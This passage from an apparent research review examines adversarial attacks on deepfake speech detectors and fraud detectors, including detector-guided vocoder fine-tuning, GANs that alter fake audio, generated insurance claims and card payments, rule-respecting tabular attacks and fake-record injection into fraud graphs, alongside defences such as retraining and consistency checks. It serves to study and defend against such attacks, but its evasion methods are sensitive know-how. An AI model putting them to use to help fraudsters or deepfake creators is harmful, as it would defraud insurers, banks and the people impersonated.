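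Unlike a frozen detector, however, Saito's discriminator kept learning during training, so it could find new flaws as the synthesiser removed old ones. With a frozen detector, the vocoder might learn to avoid the flaws that the detector recognises, or it might produce sounds that mislead the detector without being more natural. If the detector loss caused the better quality scores, they suggest that at least some of the changes were real improvements.

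### Did the detector loss cause the changes?

The experiment compared the original vocoder with two that were trained further, but not with one fine-tuned for equally long without the detector loss. The fine-tuning used spectrograms produced by FastSpeech 2 as well as spectrograms of real speech, and Cui and colleagues say this made the output more stable. Training on FastSpeech 2's spectrograms could therefore have improved the sound even without the detector loss.

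Fine-tuning without the detector loss might also have raised the error rates. The detectors had trained only on the original vocoder's output, and nobody retrained them after fine-tuning, which could have removed traces they relied on. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) identifies unseen methods of speech generation as the hardest problem for detectors. Even without an attack, AASIST had an EER of 49.1% on an unfamiliar Chinese dataset in *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025).

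An experiment in *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) gives more direct evidence. The researchers fine-tuned a synthesiser, including its vocoder, to reproduce speakers' identities more closely, and did not use a deepfake detector in training. A detector flagged 12.6% of the fine-tuned synthesiser's speech as fake, compared with 55.9% for the original synthesiser and 8.1% for real recordings. They suspect that changes to the vocoder caused the drop, but they tested only one detector and describe the result as exploratory.

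Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) came closest to the missing comparison in *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*. They also used BigVGAN, but left it unchanged and fine-tuned F5-TTS, the model that produces the spectrograms. They guided the fine-tuning with a new discriminator and used three other detectors only for testing. All three still did worse on speech from the fine-tuned synthesiser. EER rose most for AASIST-L, a smaller version of AASIST, from 28.8% to 47.7% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

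Loudness accounted for 64% of that increase. When Shin and colleagues gave the original synthesiser's clips the same volume as the fine-tuned one's, AASIST-L's EER rose to 40.9%. Cui and colleagues do not report a similar test.

The other increases found by Shin and colleagues were between 0.6 and 5.4 percentage points, far below the 20 to 40 points in Cui's experiment. This difference and the further rise when Cui and colleagues added TSSD to the training both suggest that the detector loss had a strong effect of its own. But the two teams changed different parts of different synthesisers, and Shin's fine-tuning was itself adversarial, so it is unclear how much of the rise in Cui's experiment would have occurred without the detector loss.

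The results may also depend on the choice of synthesiser. *ShiftySpeech* (2025) trained detectors on one vocoder at a time and found that BigVGAN and Vocos, a vocoder of a different design, were consistently harder to detect than others in one set of tests. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that speech from a GAN vocoder was the easiest to detect, with an AUC of 0.976, compared with 0.882 for Vocos. In Shin's tests, however, one detector was much better at telling real speech from Vocos reconstructions (12.0% EER) than from BigVGAN reconstructions (38.0% EER). Because these rankings are inconsistent, results for BigVGAN are a poor guide to how the attack would work with another vocoder.

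### A GAN that alters finished speech

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Farooq, Khan and colleagues, 2025) trains a GAN to alter fake speech after synthesis, so an attacker can use the method on speech from any source without access to the synthesiser.

The generator takes a fake recording and outputs an altered version. Its loss has four parts. The first keeps the new sound wave close to the original, the second falls when frozen surrogate detectors classify the result as real, and the third is the usual GAN loss from a discriminator trained alongside the generator. The fourth is meant to preserve the words. A speech recognition model transcribes the recording before and after the change, a language model turns each transcript into a vector representing its meaning, and the loss grows as the two vectors diverge.

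On ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset of real and synthetic speech, the results varied widely between detectors:

| Detector | Attacker's access | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Res-TSSDNet | White-box | 98.5% | 26.3% |
| Inc-TSSDNet | White-box | 94.5% | 78.0% |
| RawNet2 | Black-box | 95.8% | 91.9% |
| ResNet | Black-box | 99.1% | 85.9% |
| MS-ResNet | Black-box | 94.7% | 84.5% |

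The abstract's white-box figure, a fall from 98% to 26%, is for Res-TSSDNet alone. Inc-TSSDNet lost only 16.5 points, even though the generator trained against both, according to the paper's results section. The black-box figure, a fall from 94% to 84%, is for MS-ResNet. But one passage lists MS-ResNet among the surrogates used in training, which would make it a white-box target. Another passage lists Inc-TSSDNet instead.

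The attack also transferred unevenly to detectors with the same design as the surrogates but a different size. Accuracy fell to 41.8% and 54.4% for two smaller versions but only to about 84% for two larger ones. The attack transferred better on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech from online media and other everyday sources. On that dataset, RawNet2's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 64.0% and ResNet's from 98.2% to 62.9%.

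These accuracies are not comparable with Cui's equal error rates. Accuracy depends on the threshold and on the proportion of fakes in the test, and a detector can have both high accuracy and a high equal error rate. Warren and colleagues, for example, report 93% accuracy and an equal error rate of 24.7% for theirs. The accuracies after Farooq's attack seem to cover only fake speech. One detector's accuracy fell to 0.38% on In-the-Wild, which would be impossible if the test included many unaltered real clips. The closest figure in Cui's experiment is the 7.3% of fakes that RawNet2 still detected.

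Farooq and colleagues also provide weaker evidence of quality, because they report high scores on automated measures of similarity but no listening test. The similarity in meaning between transcripts was 0.95 out of 1 on ASVspoof 2019 and 0.87 on In-the-Wild. A high score doesn't guarantee that the words are the same, and some transcripts in the paper's examples changed.

### Does retraining restore detection?

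Cui and colleagues didn't retrain their detectors, but Shin and colleagues did. They continued training a detector called XLS-R SLS on about 2,580 real recordings, paired with synthetic versions from their fine-tuned synthesiser. They did this once with LibriSpeech and once with VCTK, another speech collection:

| Test speech | EER before retraining | After retraining on LibriSpeech | After retraining on VCTK |
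|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned synthesiser, LibriSpeech | 19.42% | 1.71% | 7.46% |
| Original synthesiser, LibriSpeech | 15.46% | 1.42% | 5.92% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone and internet calls | 2.87% | 8.35% | 3.35% |
| In-the-Wild | 7.46% | 10.66% | 9.53% |

Retraining the detector restored its ability to detect speech from the fine-tuned synthesiser. It also improved detection of speech from the original synthesiser, which was not in the new training data. The fine-tuned speech must still have contained traces of synthesis that the detector had not learned to use before retraining. The same may be true of speech from Cui's vocoders, although the vocoders' training suppressed the traces more directly.

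Retraining raised the error rate on older tests. The detector retrained on LibriSpeech did best on LibriSpeech fakes but made almost three times as many errors on phone and internet calls. A defender would probably have to mix the new fakes with older training data, though Shin and colleagues didn't test this.

Retraining works better for some detectors than for others. *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025) tested it on speech from FOICE, a face-to-voice system. After fine-tuning on this speech, AASIST and one other detector were almost perfect, while two more improved but remained less reliable.

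*SHIELD* (Uddin, Khan and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as Farooq and colleagues, presents a defence against GANs that alter finished speech. The defence passes every recording through its own generator and gives the detector both versions. A real recording should change noticeably as it picks up the generator's traces, whereas one that an attacker has already altered with a GAN should change less because it already contains similar traces.

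SHIELD distinguished real from altered speech with average accuracies of 98.1% to 99.6% across three datasets. When the attacker and defender used different generators, the averages were still 98.6% to 98.9%, while three older defences scored between 53.1% and 85.1%. The tests didn't include unaltered fakes or an attacker who trains a new generator against the finished defence.

Detectors that learn to recognise neural processing may also flag real recordings, because many programs use neural networks to remove noise from speech. *AUDDT* (2025) found that one detector classified 82% of real recordings processed this way as fake. It argues that training on real speech rebuilt by a vocoder, a common way to improve detectors, will increase these false alarms, but it didn't compare detectors with and without that training.

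A detector can instead rely on features that a vocoder influences less. Warren and colleagues built one that uses pitch and voice quality, including small irregularities in the timing and loudness of successive vocal-fold vibrations. Fine-tuning a vocoder should leave overall pitch mostly unchanged, but it could change the irregularities, which were among the most important features. The detector's EER of 24.7% on ordinary fakes is no better than AASIST's 23.3% on Cui's adversarial speech, although the tests used different data.

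### When the attacker adapts again

After a defender retrains a detector, an attacker with access to the new version can train against it too. *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (Alavi, 2026) tested this for a simpler attack, in which one learned filter changes the balance of frequencies in all the fake speech. During training, a small set of filters kept changing to mislead the current detector, while the detector learned to classify the filtered speech correctly. Alavi then developed a new filter against each finished detector.

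On ASVspoof 2019, this training cut the EER under attack from 14.0% to 6.9%, but raised the EER on unfiltered speech from 0.5% to 2.6%. On In-the-Wild, a version trained with weaker filters had an EER of 27.8% under attack, compared with 37.2% for the standard detector. A simple form of adversarial training with added noise raised the EER there to 44.9%. Training against a particular attack therefore helped even when the attacker adapted, but the detector still misclassified more than a quarter of everyday recordings. A vocoder can alter speech in many more ways than a single filter, so a detector retrained on Cui's speech might do worse against a newly trained vocoder.

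Stopping the detector's training earlier may help as much as training it on filtered speech. Alavi saved versions of each detector during training and chose among them by their performance on synthesisers absent from the training data. In a smaller test, the standard detector chosen this way had an EER of 18.3% under attack, compared with 19.5% for one trained against worst-case filters. On unfiltered speech, its error rate was 5.1%, about half the other detector's 10.5%. The chosen versions usually came from the first few rounds of training, probably before the detectors relied too much on traces of the synthesisers they were trained on.

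## Generated insurance claims and card transactions

A fraud detector receives an insurance claim or a card payment as a row of fields, such as an amount, a date and a postcode. A generated record is useful to a fraudster only if it is valid and pays out. The highest success rate reported for generated claims comes from a test that did not check whether the claims were valid or would pay out.

### A generator trained to get claims accepted

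Pang and Li (2025), in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, trained a GAN to generate claims, and two fraud detectors accepted these as honest 99% of the time. Despite the title, the data seem to come from car insurance. Pang and Li used a public dataset of 1,000 claims with 38 fields, and the fields that most influenced their detectors included incident severity, the amount claimed for the vehicle and the customer's hobbies. These details match a file that Aqqad (2023) published as *insurance_claims*. Hughes, Gorst and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation into Vehicle Insurance Claims Fraud*, show that this file contains 1,000 claims with the make and model of each car, and that 247 of the claims are marked as fraud.

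Pang and Li trained five detectors on three quarters of the claims and tested them on 200 others. The detectors were an LSTM, XGBoost, LightGBM, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine. An LSTM is a neural network designed for sequences, while XGBoost and LightGBM build a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Accuracy ranged from 70.0% to 82.5%, with XGBoost the best. The 99% figure covers only the LSTM and XGBoost.

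The paper introduces the ordinary GAN objective, but the loss that finally updates the generator contains no discriminator:

$$\mathcal{L}_G=\mathrm{BCE}\big(S(G(z)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $G(z)$ is the generated claim, and $S$ is the target model or a surrogate. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) measures how far the model's output is from the label the attacker wants. If that label is "not fraud" and $S$ gives the probability of fraud, the loss is $-\log(1-S(G(z)))$. Cui and colleagues added the same kind of term to their vocoder's ordinary loss, but Pang and Li's final loss has no term that keeps the output similar to a real claim.

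The noise also changes during training. Pang and Li use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step, the detector's output determines a reward. The system then adds a random change to $z$, scaled by how the latest reward compares with the rewards so far.

Pang and Li assume an attacker who sees the detector's outputs but has neither its training data nor its internals. They don't report how many claims the attacker would have to submit. The loss also needs a gradient, which can't be computed for XGBoost and can be computed for the LSTM only with access to its internals. The attacker could use a surrogate model to get a gradient, but Pang and Li don't explain how to train one without data.

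### What the 99% measures

The abstract describes subtle changes to real insurance records, but the generator starts from noise. The rows it produces don't describe real events, honest or fraudulent, so a detector that accepts such a row hasn't clearly made a mistake.

The detectors were also easy to pass before the attack. A program that answered "not fraud" to every claim in Aqqad's file would be right 75.3% of the time, and the LSTM's accuracy was 75.0%. Its F1 score, which combines the frauds caught with the errors made, was 0.419. For 50 errors in 200 claims, Pang and Li's formula gives this score if the LSTM caught 18 frauds:

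$$F_1=\frac{2\times 18}{2\times 18+50}=0.419$$

The test set probably contained about 50 frauds, so the LSTM missed almost two thirds of them without any attack and accepted about 82% of all the claims. Those figures are the baseline for the 99%.

Random noise did nearly as well as the GAN against XGBoost. Pang and Li added strong noise to real claims and kept trying until the detector made an error, which cut XGBoost's accuracy to 7%, compared with 1% for the GAN. The GAN did clearly better against the LSTM, where noise and three gradient attacks all left accuracy at about 29%. But the GAN could output any values, while the other attacks had to start from a real claim.

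Pang and Li report no check that the generated claims were valid. In the rows that Hughes and colleagues show, the total claim is the sum of the injury, property and vehicle amounts (for example, 6,510 + 13,020 + 52,080 = 71,610). An insurer could reject any claim that breaks this rule before it reaches a detector. The generator's last layer has only 12 outputs, and the paper doesn't explain how they become a 38-field record.

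The loss also doesn't account for the amount claimed or reward variety. A claim for nothing might pass easily, and so might a thousand copies of one successful claim. The result shows that an optimiser can find inputs that these two detectors accept, but it is very weak evidence that anyone could get a false claim paid.

### Starting from the detector's own mistakes

In *Undermining Image and Text Classification Algorithms Using Adversarial Attacks*, Lunga and Sreehari (2024) took about 20,000 records from a public dataset on bank-account fraud, half of them fraudulent, and trained a decision tree, a random forest (a vote among many trees) and XGBoost. All three models misclassified the same 153 test records, 139 fraudulent and 14 honest. The researchers then used these real records to generate similar ones in two ways.

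One was SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, which creates records between existing ones. It takes a record $x_i$, picks a similar record $x_j$ of the same class, and chooses a random point on the line between them:

$$x_{\text{new}}=x_i+u\,(x_j-x_i),\qquad 0\le u\le 1$$

Suppose the applicants in two missed frauds are aged 30 and 50 and asked for credit of 500 and 1,500, respectively. With $u=0.25$, the applicant in the new record is 35 and asks for 750. Defenders normally use SMOTE to give a detector more examples of rare frauds. Lunga and Sreehari used it to increase the number of honest records from 14 to 139.

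The other method was CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables that mix numbers and categories. It learned the pattern of the 153 records and generated new ones. Performance fell sharply on the resulting test data:

| Detector | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Frauds caught before | Frauds caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 91.2% | 68.8% | 91% | 58% |
| Random forest | 94.2% | 62.1% | 89% | 45% |
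| XGBoost | 94.1% | 65.9% | 91% | 53% |

Neither SMOTE nor CTGAN has a term that rewards misleading a detector, so the generated records are adversarial only because of the choice of starting records. A point between two records that the detector misclassified will often be misclassified too, so some fall in accuracy was almost certain. The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many of the 3,994 records in the second test were generated.

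There is more reason to trust this method's labels than Pang and Li's, since each SMOTE record lies between two real records of the same class. But the new label is still an assumption, and the generated records can be invalid here too. Lunga and Sreehari replaced categories such as payment type and employment status with numbers. The midpoint between payment types 1 and 4 is 2.5, which isn't a payment type, and rounding it gives a type that neither original record used. The attacker also needs thousands of records with their true labels and every detector's output for each, which few people outside a bank could obtain.

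### What a card fraudster can control

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, start from what someone with a stolen card can do. They divide a transaction into three groups of fields:

$$x=\langle x_c,\,x_k,\,x_u\rangle$$

The fraudster chooses $x_c$, which includes the amount. The fields in $x_k$, such as the card number, are known but fixed. The fraudster neither knows nor controls $x_u$, which summarises earlier payments with the same card or at the same shop terminal. A payment of 900 euros may be routine for one card and the largest ever made with another, and a thief usually can't tell which card is which. (An attacker might try to alter the history itself by adding fake records, as attacks on fraud graphs do.)

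Someone attacking an image classifier can often test thousands of versions of an image before using one. A card fraudster can only test by attempting real payments, and a refusal may get the card blocked. The next card has a different history, so a pattern that worked on the last one may fail. The fraudster has to learn what works while making as much money as possible from a limited supply of cards.

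In one way, evading card fraud detection is easier than attacking images. Investigators look only at the few most suspicious payments, so a fraudulent payment only has to pass the automatic checks. It doesn't have to resemble an original or seem normal to a person. This is less true of insurance, where staff assess more of the cases. According to Aqqad, the labels in the claims file came from both manual and automated checks.

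By this standard, Pang and Li gave their attacker far too many advantages. Their generator can set every field, presumably including how long the customer has held the policy, and there is no penalty for a rejected claim. A surrogate model would reduce the number of risky attempts, and *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that gradient-based adversarial examples transfer between card-fraud detectors. But Lunghi and colleagues point out that training a surrogate generally requires labelled transactions, which are hard to get.

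The FRAUD-RLA attack uses reinforcement learning instead of a GAN. It receives the known fields of a payment, proposes values for the fields it controls, and earns a reward of 1 whenever the detector accepts the payment. In a test on simulated payments where the attack had no access to the card's or terminal's history, 97% of 4,000 frauds passed a neural network, but only 28% passed a random forest. The neural network had caught 81% of ordinary frauds and the random forest 82%. The best simpler method, which imitated genuine payments, succeeded 33% of the time against the neural network and 26% against the random forest.

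The random forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so FRAUD-RLA gained little against it. Even among the attack's first 300 frauds, 80% got past the neural network. However, the detectors never changed during the attack, and the simulation didn't limit the number of attempts. Lunghi and colleagues say the method isn't ready for use against a real system, partly because it can't handle categorical data.

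### When a record breaks its own rules

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such limits change the results. Its main attack was CAPGD, a version of PGD adapted to tables, run with white-box access to a neural network. It also used Square Attack, which needs only queries. The study used no generator, but whether a record is valid and whether the attacker could have changed those fields matter just as much when a GAN produced the record.

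Their clearest example is a loan. The amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $t$ determine the monthly instalment:

$$\text{instalment}=L\cdot\frac{r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}$$

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,200 but leaves the instalment unchanged, the record is invalid, because the correct instalment is 305.57. A lender's software could reject it without using a fraud detector.

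Zeng and colleagues compared two ways to handle invalid records. The first runs an ordinary attack and discards them afterwards, and the second repairs the record after every step of the attack. For loans, the repair recalculates the instalment from the formula. For a category such as card type, an ordinary attack can produce a mixture, say 0.9 Visa and 0.1 Mastercard, and the repair keeps only the largest part. A third version also limited the attack to fields that a real attacker could change. A borrower can misstate income, for example, but can't edit a credit bureau's records.

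They then counted the records that were valid and had changed the neural network's decision. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Dataset | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Rules enforced during the attack | Rules enforced, only reachable fields changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

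The loan figure of 3.7 is low mostly because the attack is crude, so it is weak evidence that the detector is safe. An ordinary attack makes small, separate changes to the amount, rate and instalment, and the results almost never satisfy the formula that links them. An attacker who knows the formula can change all three consistently. This kind of attack had 2,832.3 valid successes, about 11% of the roughly 26,800 loans in the test set.

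The count rose again when the attacker could change fewer fields, because a larger share of the changed decisions came from valid records. Zeng and colleagues report that this share was 73.2% with the rules enforced and 100% with the extra limit. Dividing the counts by these shares gives about 2,830 changed decisions in both versions. The limit therefore didn't reduce the number of changed decisions, because the fields that mattered were ones a borrower can influence. It also stopped the attack from altering fields in ways that break other rules, such as the rule that a customer can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

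On IEEE-CIS, the same limit cut the number of decisions the attack changed from about 198, just under half of them with valid records, to only 4.3. The attacker evidently can't reach most of the information this detector relies on. A bank can use this result when it chooses which fields a detector should use, and Lunghi and colleagues are working on training detectors to rely more on fields that fraudsters can't see or change.

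These counts include decisions that changed in either direction, so some of the 2,832.3 may be good loans that the attack made look bad, which wouldn't help a dishonest borrower. The loan data also concern default, not fraud. But the attack couldn't change a card's type, whereas a real fraudster might use another kind of card. It could change each value by at most 0.1, so the 1 that marks the card's type could fall only to 0.9, and the repair would always restore the original type. XGBoost, a common choice in practice, can't supply the gradients CAPGD needs, and Zeng and colleagues didn't run a rule-enforcing version of Square Attack.

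Discarding invalid records can reverse the ranking of detectors. Under Square Attack on IEEE-CIS, the neural network did best of three models and XGBoost did worst, but the two swapped places after the researchers removed invalid records. The neural network's score was then almost the same as without an attack, so the second ranking probably reflects ordinary performance more than resistance to attacks.

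*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool, AURORA, which gives doubtful records less weight instead of discarding them. It reduces an attack's score as the records move further from the originals, and adds a penalty for impossible categories. Silva, Maia and colleagues tested it on network intrusion data. It checks categories and overall distance but not arithmetic between fields, so a loan with the wrong instalment could still count in full.

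### Generators that repair their output

Dyrmishi, Stoian and colleagues built rule enforcement into generators in *Deep generative models as an adversarial attack strategy for tabular machine learning* (2024), two years before FraudBench. They adapted three GANs and another type of generator to alter real records much as AdvGAN alters images. A repair layer then checks each altered record against a list of rules and makes a minimal correction if the record breaks any. One example of a rule is that a customer's average transaction can't exceed the largest one.

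The repair greatly improved the best generator, a GAN called AdvWGAN. On Heloc, a home-equity credit dataset, its valid success rate against one neural network rose from 31% without the repair layer to 93% with it. That network misclassified 28% of unaltered records, so the attack without repair had achieved almost nothing. Against a transformer trained on the same data, the rate reached 95% when the repair was also part of the generator's training.

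The other three generators' success rates were rarely much higher than the error rate on unaltered records, and on one of the four datasets none were. MOEVA, an evolutionary search that improves a population of candidate records, had the highest success rate in 9 of 12 comparisons. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, found only one direct comparison of several generative designs, probably this one, and concluded that most GANs still do worse than gradient or search attacks. AdvWGAN was fast, as generators are for images, and took at most 0.16 seconds to produce a set of examples, even with repair, though a fraudster with a few dozen cards hardly needs that speed.

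### Which defences helped

Zeng and colleagues compared defences by PR-AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks frauds above honest records. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of frauds in the data, or 0.20 for the loans, where the "frauds" are defaults. The attack in these tests obeyed the rules and changed only reachable fields:

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values | Three models combined |
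|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets. Clipping pulls in any value more than three standard deviations from the average. It didn't help because the attack moved numerical fields by no more than a tenth of a standard deviation and so rarely produced an extreme value. Averaging the neural network with XGBoost and logistic regression gave much worse results on the two payment datasets. Averaging did better on a fourth dataset of card payments, but nobody can check rules there because anonymising the fields removed their meaning.

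The loan result for adversarial training is suspiciously good. The undefended neural network scored only 0.308 on unaltered loans, and the defended network scored slightly higher than that on altered ones. Zeng and colleagues trained the defended network on the same attack that they used to test it.

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested whether such protection extends to other attacks. They used nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans and altered only fields that an applicant could plausibly misstate, including income, existing debt and the purpose of the loan. Besides PGD, they used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and random corruption, which sets some fields to extreme values. These are the AUC scores for a transformer, the most accurate of their three models by a small margin:

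| Trained on | Unaltered loans | PGD | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered loans only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| PGD | 0.902 | 0.976 | 0.911 | 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Random corruption | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| A mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on PGD gave a score of 0.976 on altered loans and 0.902 on unaltered ones, even though an attack should make detection harder. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that PGD shifts the chosen fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. In their detailed results, the share of repaid loans classified correctly was the same with and without PGD. The attack therefore appears to have altered only loans that ended in default, which would let the model identify a default from the shift alone.

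Real applicants would misstate their income by different amounts, and some who misstate it would still repay their loans. The gains from DeepFool training are probably a better guide, because DeepFool's changes vary in size and stay close to the decision boundary. Those gains are modest, from 0.856 to 0.907 against DeepFool and from 0.868 to 0.894 against PGD. None of the gradient-based training helped against random corruption. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection and hardly affected performance on unaltered loans, and the same pattern appeared in data from a second lender, Prosper.

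These attacks also broke rules, because they changed income and the debt-to-income ratio separately, although the ratio depends on income. Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend combining mixed training with consistency checks and verification against outside sources. The FraudBench loan results suggest using consistency checks against attacks that ignore the rules, since the checks stopped all but a handful of those. They can't stop an applicant who gets the arithmetic right, so a lender would still have to verify the income.

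## MonTi: a transformer that adds fake records to a fraud graph

Insurers and online platforms can also look for fraud in the connections between records. Several claims may look ordinary individually, but a shared phone number or doctor can tie them together. MonTi, a transformer-based generator, attacks detectors that use such connections. It leaves a gang's fraudulent records unchanged and adds fake records around them, so that the detector mistakes the gang's records for honest ones. Choi, Kim and Whang tested it on fake news, fake reviews and medical insurance claims in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2025).

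### How neighbours change a fraud score

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link them. In a fraud graph, each node is a record, and an edge joins two records that have something in common. YelpChi, a public graph of about 46,000 reviews, links reviews by the same user. It also links reviews of the same product if they appeared in the same month or gave the same star rating.

A graph neural network (GNN) combines a record's own fields with those of its neighbours. In a common design, one layer computes

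$$h_v=\sigma\big(W_0\,x_v+W_1\,\bar x_v\big)$$

where $x_v$ holds the fields of record $v$, $\bar x_v$ is the average of its neighbours' fields, $W_0$ and $W_1$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. A second layer does the same with the results of the first, which brings in the neighbours' neighbours. A classifier then turns the final result into a fraud score.

To see the weakness, suppose a simplified detector averages a claim's own score with the mean score of its neighbours, and flags the claim if the result is above 0.5. Claim T scores 0.5 on its own fields. Its neighbours, A and B, score 0.8 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.7, so T's final score is 0.6 and the detector flags it. A fraudster then files two harmless-looking claims, C and D, which are linked to T and score 0.1 each. This lowers the neighbours' mean to 0.4 and T's final score to 0.45, so the detector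 no longer flags T, even though the fraudster hasn't changed T, A or B.

The effect depends on how many neighbours a record already has. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, give the general rule. If $d$ neighbours have a mean of $\mu$ and an attacker adds $b$ more with a mean of $z$, the new mean is

$$\frac{d\mu+bz}{d+b}$$

If T had 20 neighbours with a mean of 0.7, claims C and D would lower its final score only to 0.57. If T had no neighbours, a single fake claim would determine the whole average.

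Researchers have built GNNs to detect fraudsters who hide among honest records. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select which of a record's neighbours to use, mainly by similarity. GAGA sorts the neighbours into groups, partly by whether they are known frauds, known honest records or unlabelled. Fake records fall into the unlabelled group, which limits their influence.

### How MonTi builds the fake records

MonTi adds records because changing existing ones would require privileged access. The detector has already finished training, so this is evasion, not poisoning. If $T$ is the set of the gang's records and $G'$ is the graph after the attack, the goal is

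$$\min_{G'}\ \sum_{t\in T}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{the detector flags } t\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad |V_{\text{fake}}|\le\Delta,\quad |E_{\text{fake}}|\le\eta$$

The budgets $\Delta$ and $\eta$ limit the number of fake records and new links.

MonTi first chooses candidates, which are real records outside the gang that the fake ones may link to. It starts with the records within two links of the gang. If there are too many, it scores them with a small network and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The score depends on a record's fields, its number of links, how many of those links lead to the gang, and a surrogate detector's summaries of the record and the gang.

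The transformer then receives the gang's records, the candidates and the fake records as one sequence. Each real record enters as a vector that combines its fields, its number of links and the surrogate's summary. Each fake record usually starts as random noise, like the input to a GAN's generator. MonTi adds a learned vector to each record's vector to mark it as gang, candidate or fake. The attention layers then update each vector using the others in the sequence.

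From these vectors, MonTi produces all the fields and links at the same time. It keeps each numerical field between the lowest and highest values in the real data. For yes-or-no fields, it switches on as many as an average real record has. The score for a link between fake record $i$ and any other record $j$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

$$e_{ij}=\cos(r_i,r_j)$$

Every fake record gets one link to a gang member. The remaining links in the budget go to the highest-scoring pairs, so some fake records may have far more links than others.

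To train the transformer, Choi and colleagues used the surrogate's scores for fraud and honesty:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max\big(s_t^{\text{fraud}}-s_t^{\text{honest}},\,0\big)$$

AdvGAN's adversarial loss has the same form. Training therefore concentrates on the gang members that the surrogate still flags.

This loss has no term that makes the fake records realistic or keeps the detector from flagging them. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey, describes a stricter attack on social networks, in which one added node must hide a fake account and pass as real itself. *JANUS* (2025) notes that many fake nodes can each look normal but together make the graph look abnormal. MonTi's limits on individual fields and on the number of links don't prevent this.

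### Why attention suits gangs

Members of a gang often share neighbours, so a fake record linked to one member can also affect other members. The best fields for a fake record depend on its links, and the best links depend on what the other fake records already cover. Attention lets MonTi account for these dependencies together, for a gang of any size.

Earlier methods simplified the problem. G-NIA, the strongest of them in most of the tests, represents the whole gang by an average, so it can't distinguish two gangs with the same average but different members. TDGIA adds fake records one after another and can't go back to adjust the early ones to fit the later ones.

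The computation required for attention grows with the square of the number of records in the sequence, so MonTi has to select candidates first. With that selection, training on the news graph took about 26 minutes, compared with about four hours for G-NIA. MonTi then generated its attacks in two minutes, while TDGIA, which optimises each attack separately, took almost three hours.

### Results on news, reviews and claims

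The news graph, GossipCop-S, contains 16,488 articles and links articles shared by several of the same Twitter users. Choi and colleagues treated fake articles shared by the same user as a gang. For YelpChi, a gang was a set of fake reviews written by the same user, or posted about the same product in the same month. The third graph, LifeIns, contains 122,792 claims from an unnamed insurer, whose experts defined the links and guided the grouping into gangs.

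In the most realistic test, the surrogate was a GCN, a plain GNN with no special provision for fraud. The table shows the share of gang records that each target model classified as honest, before and after the attack:

| Target model | News | Reviews | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0% → 88.4% | 29.8% → 55.6% | 16.4% → 18.6% |
| PC-GNN | 55.6% → 89.4% | 59.1% → 94.2% | 16.2% → 19.8% |
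| GAGA | 21.7% → 41.3% | 28.0% → 29.6% | 15.7% → 27.3% |

Before the attack, CARE-GNN missed almost half of the gang records on the news graph, so the attack accounts for about 40 of the 88.4 percentage points. On the claims graph, the attack added only 2.2 points.

Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The news graph is denser and has larger gangs, so the attacker has more ways to place links. Its numerical fields can take any value in a range, while the claims have 1,611 discrete fields, which limit what a fake claim can contain.

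This explanation is incomplete, because plain GNNs were still vulnerable on the claims graph. When both the surrogate and the target were GCNs, misclassification there rose from 27.7% to 99.5%. MonTi could therefore find effective fake claims, but they transferred poorly to specialised detectors. Using the target's own design as the surrogate helped somewhat, raising the misclassification rate to 26.8% for CARE-GNN and 35.0% for GAGA.

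On the review graph, the plain surrogate worked better for attacking CARE-GNN, leading to 55.6% misclassification compared with 31.9% when the surrogate was another CARE-GNN. The paper doesn't explain this, but CARE-GNN's abrupt choice of neighbours may give the generator a less useful gradient.

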